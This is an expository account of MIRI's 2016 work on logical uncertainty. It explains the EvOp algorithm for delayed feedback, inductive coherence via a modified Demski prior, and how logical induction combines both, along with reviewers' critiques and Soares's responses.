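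The reviewer also thought that a 2016 method by Joulani, György and Szepesvári, which adapts to observed delays, might apply directly to exponential weights. In 2020, Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended a range of earlier results to potentially unbounded delays. Both are useful when delays grow slowly enough, but no learner can make average regret vanish in P#, so a learner for P# needs a different way to compare forecasters.

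### EvOp

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an algorithm called EvOp, short for "eventually optimal", that compares forecasters only on independent subsequences, in which each prediction comes after the result of the previous one is known. This prevents a lucky guess about one coin flip from counting as a thousand correct predictions.

EvOp numbers the forecasters f_1, f_2 and so on, and works as follows:

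1. For each pair f_i and f_j and each whole number m, find the first step at which both predict and their predictions differ by more than 1/m. Wait for the result of that step, then look for the next such disagreement, and continue in this way.
2. At each of these steps, take f_i's loss minus f_j's loss and subtract a small constant, ρε/(2m²), where ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. The sum is f_i's relative score against f_j, and lower is better.
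3. Add i − j − m to the relative score. The highest value over all j and m is f_i's final score.
4. Among the forecasters that do not abstain at the current step, follow the one with the lowest final score.

The printed pseudocode differs slightly from step 1. It records when a result arrives instead of when the prediction was made, and it can replace a waiting prediction with a later one. The proof needs the version given here.

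Steps 3 and 4, like the Benford algorithm, choose among candidates by the strongest objection to each. Subtracting j and m gives less weight to rivals far down the list and to tiny disagreements. Adding i ensures that only finitely many forecasters can score below any given level.

In P# the comparison uses one prediction per coin. The loss of "always 1" is 0.25 lower than that of "always 0.5" when a coin lands heads and 0.75 higher when it lands tails, so it is 0.25 higher on average. With m = 3 and ε = 0.5, the constant in step 2 is about 0.06, so the gambler's relative score rises by about 0.19 per coin on average. "Always 1" will have lucky streaks, but every coin counts equally, and in the long run the score goes to infinity.

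### Why EvOp converges

Theorem 1 applies when the pool contains a Bayes-optimal forecaster that makes infinitely many predictions and the results of all those predictions eventually arrive. On the steps where this forecaster predicts, the difference between its loss and EvOp's tends to 0 with probability 1. The proof uses two lemmas.

Lemma 1 shows that the final score of a Bayes-optimal forecaster stays bounded. Its loss minus a rival's loss is at most a random term plus a negative term. The random term averages zero because the forecaster minimises expected loss. The negative term has magnitude at least ρ/(2m²) because the two predictions differ by more than 1/m. The probability that the total over a given number of comparisons exceeds M is at most e^(−bM), where b depends only on the loss function.

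This has to hold for every number of comparisons at once, so EvOp subtracts a small constant at each comparison. A rival then needs a larger total advantage after more comparisons, so the probabilities form a geometric series with a finite sum. Subtracting j and m makes the total over all rivals and thresholds finite. The printed proof wrongly bounds the series by its value at m = 1, although the series grows roughly like m². The conclusion still holds because subtracting m from the score reduces the probabilities exponentially.

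Lemma 2 shows that if a forecaster differs from the Bayes-optimal one by some fixed amount infinitely often, its score goes to infinity. Its expected loss is higher by at least ρ/(2m²) at each comparison, and the constant in its favour cancels only a fraction ε of this. EvOp always follows a forecaster whose score is at most B, the bound from Lemma 1, and only finitely many forecasters can ever have such a score. Those that keep disagreeing with the Bayes-optimal forecaster eventually exceed B for good, so EvOp ends up choosing among forecasters that agree with the Bayes-optimal one in the limit.

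The first version of this proof had gaps. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy noted that the number of comparisons is random, and that knowing a comparison takes place might reveal something about its result. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired "with considerable effort". Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax" and pointed to clarifications by Taylor, which confirm that the relevant quantities depend only on earlier observations. EvOp selects a prediction for comparison without looking ahead, so the selection reveals nothing about the result. The revised paper also bounds the probability for each fixed number of comparisons and adds up the bounds, as the reviewer had suggested.

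### Speed, and what the theorem leaves out

Theorem 2 bounds the speed of learning when the pool is finite and its members keep disagreeing and never abstain. Let g bound how long results take to arrive, and let h bound the wait for the next disagreement. With probability at least 1 − p, EvOp has converged by a time proportional to (h∘g)^(log 1/p)(1), that is, g and then h applied repeatedly, a number of times proportional to log(1/p). (The paper has log p, which is negative.) Garrabrant and colleagues write that to call these bounds weak "is an understatement". Each further comparison reduces the chance of error by a constant factor but requires waiting for another result and another disagreement. In P# this makes each comparison take about ten times as long as the last. If g(n) were 2^n, the waiting time would grow like a tower of twos. If the outcomes come from running every program, some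 results never arrive, so no finite g exists.

The need for a Bayes-optimal forecaster is a greater limitation. If the best forecaster in the pool is good but slightly wrong, Theorem 1 does not guarantee that EvOp will follow it. An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy argued that the result depends mostly on this assumption, which amounts to supposing that whatever predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well. The external reviewer who had called the impossibility trivial asked why EvOp was needed at all. Soares answered that the result is not trivial, since EvOp converges on every subsequence for which the pool has a Bayes-optimal forecaster, even in environments like P# that defeat standard methods. His answer is compatible with the internal reviewer's argument, because the assumption removes the question of how to generalise from small computations to large ones, but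 a learner that adds up losses can still fail when the assumption holds.

The external reviewer also found it close to self-defeating to use an infinite pool and unlimited computing power on a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. The theorem does not strictly apply to that problem either, because computations are deterministic and its guarantee holds "with probability 1" over random outcomes. The guarantee carries over to Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every computable test that a random sequence would pass with probability 1 and contain no pattern for a program to learn. To cover the prediction of large computations, it would have to hold for sequences that look random only to fast programs, as in the irreducible patterns of 2015. Garrabrant and colleagues had no satisfactory general definition of such sequences. By analogy, they expected EvOp to work on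 them, but they saw no reason to expect it to respect logical relations, for example by giving a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

### Unbiased prices in logical induction

The difficulty with P# comes up again in *Logical Induction*, where Garrabrant and colleagues ask whether a logical inductor's prices are too high or too low on average. They define bias for a quickly computable sequence of decidable sentences and a weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandom sequences. The bias up to day n is the weighted average of price minus truth value, where the truth value is 1 for a theorem and 0 otherwise.

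Their theorem on recurring unbiasedness states that this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. It does not guarantee that the average converges, as P# illustrates. Suppose that the kth block consists of 10^(k−1) sentences that all express the same hard yes-or-no question, as the predictions of the kth coin do, and that 0.5 is the only reasonable price for each. After a block of true sentences, at least nine tenths of the sequence so far is true, so the bias is −0.4 or lower. After a block of false ones, it is 0.4 or higher. The average therefore keeps crossing 0 without converging, even though every price was reasonable.

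A second theorem, on unbiasedness from feedback, does guarantee that the bias tends to 0, but only for weightings that count sentences spaced far enough apart. All the weight must fall on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and a program must be able to decide the sentence of day f(n) in time of order f(n+1), so that each answer can be computed by about the time the next counted sentence comes up. This is nearly the same condition as independence in EvOp. A trader betting that prices are too low can buy on one of these days and work out the answer before buying again, so it never has many unsettled shares at once.

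EvOp builds its own subsequences and uses them to choose between forecasters, whereas this theorem applies to any weighting with the required spacing. The theorem does not require random outcomes or a Bayes-optimal forecaster. However, it guarantees only that the prices are right on average, while EvOp's individual predictions converge to the optimal ones.

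## April 2016: inductive coherence, and the search for one algorithm with both properties

In *Inductive Coherence*, which MIRI announced together with the paper on delayed results, Garrabrant and colleagues addressed the logical relations between claims, which EvOp leaves out. If a scheme is coherent only in the limit, its probabilities may violate these relations until it has settled the claims themselves. Inductive coherence adds a condition on the probability that a scheme gives, at stage n, to the nth sentence of a list.

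### Three rules and their consequences

An approximation scheme M is inductively coherent with respect to a theory T if it obeys three rules:

1. Contradiction rule: M_n(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as "0 = 1".
2. Implication rule: M_n(φ_n) converges whenever the sequence of sentences φ_n is quickly computable and T proves that each φ_n implies φ_(n+1).
3. Partition rule: M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, T proves that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true.

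The partition rule matters most. It applies even if the proofs that exactly one sentence is true are far too long for anyone to find by stage n. The contradiction rule supplies a sentence that can fill an empty place in a partition.

Suppose φ_n is a quickly computable sequence of theorems. Exactly one of the sentences φ_n, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so M_n(φ_n) + 2·M_n(⊥) tends to 1 by the partition rule. Since M_n(⊥) tends to 0, M_n(φ_n) tends to 1. For example, if a program f outputs 0 or 1 for every n, the probability of "f(n) is 0 or 1" at stage n approaches 1, however long f takes to run.

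Now suppose that T proves φ_n and ψ_n equivalent for every n, and that both sequences are quickly computable. The partition rule applies to φ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥, and also to ψ_n, "not φ_n" and ⊥:

- M_n(φ_n) + M_n(not φ_n) + M_n(⊥) tends to 1
- M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(not φ_n) + M_n(⊥) tends to 1

Subtracting one line from the other shows that M_n(φ_n) − M_n(ψ_n) tends to 0, so the probabilities of φ_n and ψ_n approach each other even if the proofs of equivalence grow faster than exponentially.

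The partition rule extends from three sequences to any fixed number, because "or" can join two sentences into one. A list that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable, so the rules apply to it, and they imply that M converges to a coherent distribution.

Handling infinite lists of mutually exclusive sentences, such as "the program outputs 1", "the program outputs 2" and so on, requires the implication rule. Let φ_n be such a list and let ψ_n say that at least one of the first n sentences is true. Each ψ_n implies the next, so M_n(ψ_n) tends to some number p. M_n(ψ_(n−1)) has the same limit, because the implication rule also covers a sequence that uses ψ_n at even stages and ψ_(n−1) at odd ones. (The paper omits this step.) Exactly one of ψ_(n−1), φ_n and "not ψ_n" is true. The probability of the first tends to p and that of the last tends to 1 − p, so M_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

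### Theories built from random programs

Garrabrant and colleagues modified Demski's prior to show that an inductively coherent scheme exists. Demski's process builds a random theory by adding one sentence at a time. The modified process instead adds the whole output of a random program, which can be an infinite list of sentences.

The process starts with T and repeatedly draws a program by feeding coin flips to a universal machine, so each draw has probability 2^(−k) of producing a given program encoded in k bits. If the program's output is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds all of the output's sentences to the theory; otherwise it discards the program. For every sentence φ, a program that prints only φ and one that prints only "not φ" will eventually come up, so with probability 1 the result is a complete consistent theory, T*. The new prior, P*(φ), is the probability that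 T* contains φ.

The change matters when φ_n is a theorem whose proof is too long to find by stage n. If every draw supplied one sentence, φ_n and its negation would have similar chances of being drawn first, and a limited search could not refute the negation. But a single short program can print the whole sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, and it is likely to be drawn early. A program that prints "not φ_n" for one large n has to specify n, so it will probably be drawn later, when φ_n is already in the theory.

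Like Demski's original program, the approximation scheme M* can check consistency only up to a limit. It uses a finite version of the process, called Claims_n:

1. Start with the first n axioms of T.
2. Draw 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each, and run each string as a program for 2^n steps.
3. Take the programs in order. Add a program's sentences if a consistency check, Con_n, accepts them together with the sentences already on the list.

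M*_n(φ) is the probability that φ is on the final list, which a computer can find exactly by trying every possible set of strings.

Con_n rejects a set of sentences if a proof of length 2^n or less derives a contradiction from it. It also rejects the set if, for some subset S and some sentence φ of length 2^n or less, it rejects both S with φ added and S with "not φ" added. A set that fails this second test is inconsistent, but a direct proof of this might be longer than 2^n. The printed code would call itself on the same sets forever, so a working version would start from the sets with short refutations and repeat the second test until it rejects nothing new.

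The second test ensures that if Con_n accepts a set of sentences, it also accepts that set with either φ or "not φ" added, for any φ of length up to 2^n. Adding sentences to a rejected set never makes Con_n accept it.

These two facts ensure that, for any quickly computable sequence, Claims_n almost always contains exactly one of φ_n and its negation. A program can specify n in about 2·log2(n) bits, so each draw has a chance of order 1/n² of printing only φ_n, and a similar chance of printing only its negation. With 2^n draws, both almost certainly come up. If Con_n rejects the first one, it would still reject that sentence later, so by the closure property it must accept the other. It never accepts both, because together they have a short refutation.

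### Accepting theorems before their proofs

Lemma 1 of the paper states that M*_n(φ_n) tends to 1 for every quickly computable sequence of theorems. Let the string w encode a program that prints the sequence in order, and let ε be a small allowance for error.

We can choose N_0 large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ε/2, one of the first 2^(N_0) strings begins with w. Because the program needs only polynomial time, we can also make N_0 large enough that the program prints φ_n within 2^n steps for every n ≥ N_0.

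There are finitely many ways to combine the first 2^(N_0) programs, and every combination that is inconsistent with T has a finite proof of its inconsistency. For some larger number N_1, Con_n therefore rejects all the inconsistent combinations whenever n ≥ N_1, again with probability at least 1 − ε/2. (The paper makes this claim about the first 2^(N_1) programs. That is too many, since raising N_1 brings in new programs whose inconsistencies may take longer to find, but the proof needs only the first 2^(N_0).)

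So from stage N_1 onwards, everything on the list when w comes up is consistent with T. The program encoded by w prints only theorems of T, so adding its output keeps the list consistent, and Con_n never rejects a consistent set. Therefore φ_n is on the final list with probability at least 1 − ε. This argument doesn't require a proof of φ_n, because the sentence is accepted on the grounds that the program that printed it has not produced a contradiction.

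The partition rule follows from this lemma. The sentences "exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true" are a quickly computable sequence of theorems, so they get onto the list. Claims_n also includes either each of the three sentences or its negation. Con_n rules out short contradictions, so exactly one of the three is included, and their probabilities add up to 1 in the limit.

A reviewer for Open Philanthropy estimated that the running time is doubly exponential in n. Trying every possible set of strings alone takes that long, because 2^n strings of 2^n bits each have 2^(4^n) possible values. That is 2^64, or about 18 quintillion, at stage 3, and 2^256 at stage 4.

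### Nine digits and no frequencies

Inductive coherence places no condition on how often sentences of a given kind turn out true. The nine sequences "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is d", one for each d from 1 to 9, are all quickly computable. T proves for each n that exactly one of the nine sentences is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1 in the limit.

The frequencies of Benford's law (0.301 for the digit 1) meet this requirement, but so would a probability of 1/9 for each digit, or a probability of 1 for the digit 1 and 0 for the others. The nine probabilities need not converge as n grows, because the implication rule does not apply to these sequences.

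There is no reason to expect M* to give 0.301 either. Until Con_n can rule out the wrong digits, the result depends on which claim about the digit comes up first. That depends on the lengths of the programs that print these claims, which in turn depend on the choice of universal machine. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged the problem with their own example, a series of computations that output a 1 on a tenth of their inputs and otherwise look unpredictable. They had no reason to expect an inductively coherent scheme to arrive at 1/10.

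### The reviews

Open Philanthropy also commissioned three reviews of *Inductive Coherence*, then called "Uniform Coherence". Soares had predicted with 60% probability that the two outside reviewers would give a lukewarm response, and both were unenthusiastic.

One of them asked why these properties were the right ones, and saw no reason to care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The result on infinite lists shows the purpose of the implication rule, but it doesn't answer the wider question, because the paper doesn't derive its three rules from a deeper principle. Soares did not address this point.

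The same reviewer objected that someone who must decide after a short time has no assurance that M_n(φ) is close to its limit, and suspected that no algorithm could tell. For M* this is correct in the sense that no program can determine, for every φ, n and ε, whether M*_n(φ) is within ε of its limit. Such a program would make it possible to compute every limit to any desired accuracy. If φ is a theorem, the limit is 1. Otherwise, "not φ" is consistent with T and has a positive chance of coming up on the first draw, so the limit for φ is below 1. One could then search for a proof of φ while computing its limit ever more accurately, until either a proof was found or the limit was shown to be below 1. This would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

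The other outside reviewer wanted a natural example in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares agreed that the lack of one was a weakness and suggested the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which include infinitely many axioms of induction. He said that Solomonoff induction and Demski's original prior treat these axioms as independent, so they give probability 0 to all of them being true together. The modified prior avoids this even when T does not contain them, because a single program can print them all. Soares defended the algorithm's doubly exponential running time as progress, since existing theories of ideal induction are not computable at all.

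Open Philanthropy's internal reviewer doubted that the paper would help make AI systems safe. A system that misses some patterns could be safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated, whereas an inductively coherent one could be certain of something false at any given finite stage. The reviewer found more promise in work on double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it anyway. He said MIRI aimed to use simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. That is a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't weaken the objection about finite stages.

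Soares also conceded that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delayed results was "particularly compelling on its own". He found it interesting that the simple methods for achieving the two properties did not fit together.

### Why the two methods resisted combination

When MIRI announced the two papers in April 2016, it described the open problem as finding one algorithm with both properties. Both methods already learn to give probability 1 to any class of theorems that a program can recognise quickly. The difficulty arises with sentences whose individual truth values are unpredictable.

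M* accepts or rejects a program's whole output. It rejects a program that guesses the first digits of 3↑^n 3 as soon as Con_n finds one wrong guess, even if the program is right 30% of the time. EvOp tracks how accurate forecasters have been, but it treats every prediction as a separate number. It might follow one forecaster on "the first digit is a 1" and another on "the first digit is not a 1", without ensuring that their predictions add up to 1.

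MIRI's September announcement traces logical induction to Garrabrant's attempts to achieve both properties at once. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the competing predictors with traders. A trader is given the prices that result from all the trading and has to find only one flaw in them. It does not have to assess every sentence, or even whether the sentences it trades are true.

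Suppose the prices of the nine first-digit sentences add up to $1.20. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and pay out only $1, because exactly one of the sentences is true. It gains 20 cents without knowing anything about the digit. Now suppose the prices add up to $1 but each is about 11 cents. If the digits follow Benford's law and are otherwise unpredictable, a second trader can keep buying "the first digit is a 1" and gain an average of 19 cents per share. Either trader could exploit the market if the mispricing kept recurring, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually both add up to $1 and match the Benford frequencies.

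### Provability induction and affine coherence

Provability induction is the counterpart of the result on theorems. For a quickly computable sequence of sentences φ_n, the price of φ_n on day n tends to 1 if every φ_n is a theorem and to 0 if every φ_n is disprovable. Both cases follow from the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, because a sequence of theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1 and a sequence of disprovable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 0.

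Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. Checking the nth sentence on day n is arbitrary. For example, the even-numbered sentences also form a quickly computable sequence of theorems, so the price of φ_(2n) on day n tends to 1 as well.

Affine coherence covers relations between sentences. Let A_n be a weighted sum of sentences, such as φ_n + ψ_n + χ_n or ψ_n − φ_n. Replacing every true sentence with 1 and every false one with 0 gives the value of A_n under a truth assignment. Replacing each sentence with its price on day n gives P_n(A_n), and using the limits of the prices gives P_∞(A_n). An efficient program must be able to generate the weights, which may depend continuously on prices, and their total size must stay bounded. The theorem then states that

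lim inf (min A_n) ≤ lim inf P_∞(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_n(A_n),

lim sup P_n(A_n) ≤ lim sup P_∞(A_n) ≤ lim sup (max A_n).

Here min A_n and max A_n are the lowest and highest values under any truth assignment consistent with the theory, and lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest levels a sequence keeps returning to. Any linear relation that always holds between the truth values therefore holds in the limit between the prices on day n. For example, if exactly three of seven sentences are true for every n, the sum of their prices approaches 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

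All three rules of inductive coherence follow:

- The price of ⊥ tends to 0 by provability induction.
- If exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, their sum is 1 under every consistent truth assignment, so their prices on day n add up to 1 in the limit.
- If each φ_n implies the next, the limiting prices P_∞(φ_n) never decrease as n grows, because they are coherent. They therefore converge, and affine coherence forces the prices on day n to the same value.

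### Running time and finite stages

The reviewers' objections about running time and finite stages still applied to logical induction. On day n, the published algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. It scales down their orders so that each trader stays within a budget under every truth assignment consistent with the proofs so far, and it gives less weight to traders later in the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders would gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices always exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues called the running time "abysmal" and gave no exact figure, because the running time depends on how one lists the traders and the fractions to try as prices.

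They also proved, by much the same argument as the one above for M*, that no computable function bounds how long a logical inductor takes to bring the price of each theorem to within ε of 1. The criterion doesn't guarantee reasonable prices on any particular day either. A logical inductor still satisfies it if every price on day 23 is changed to 0, because a trader can profit from the mistake only once.

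In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues listed the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as future work. They also had no way to direct the algorithm's computation towards a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.
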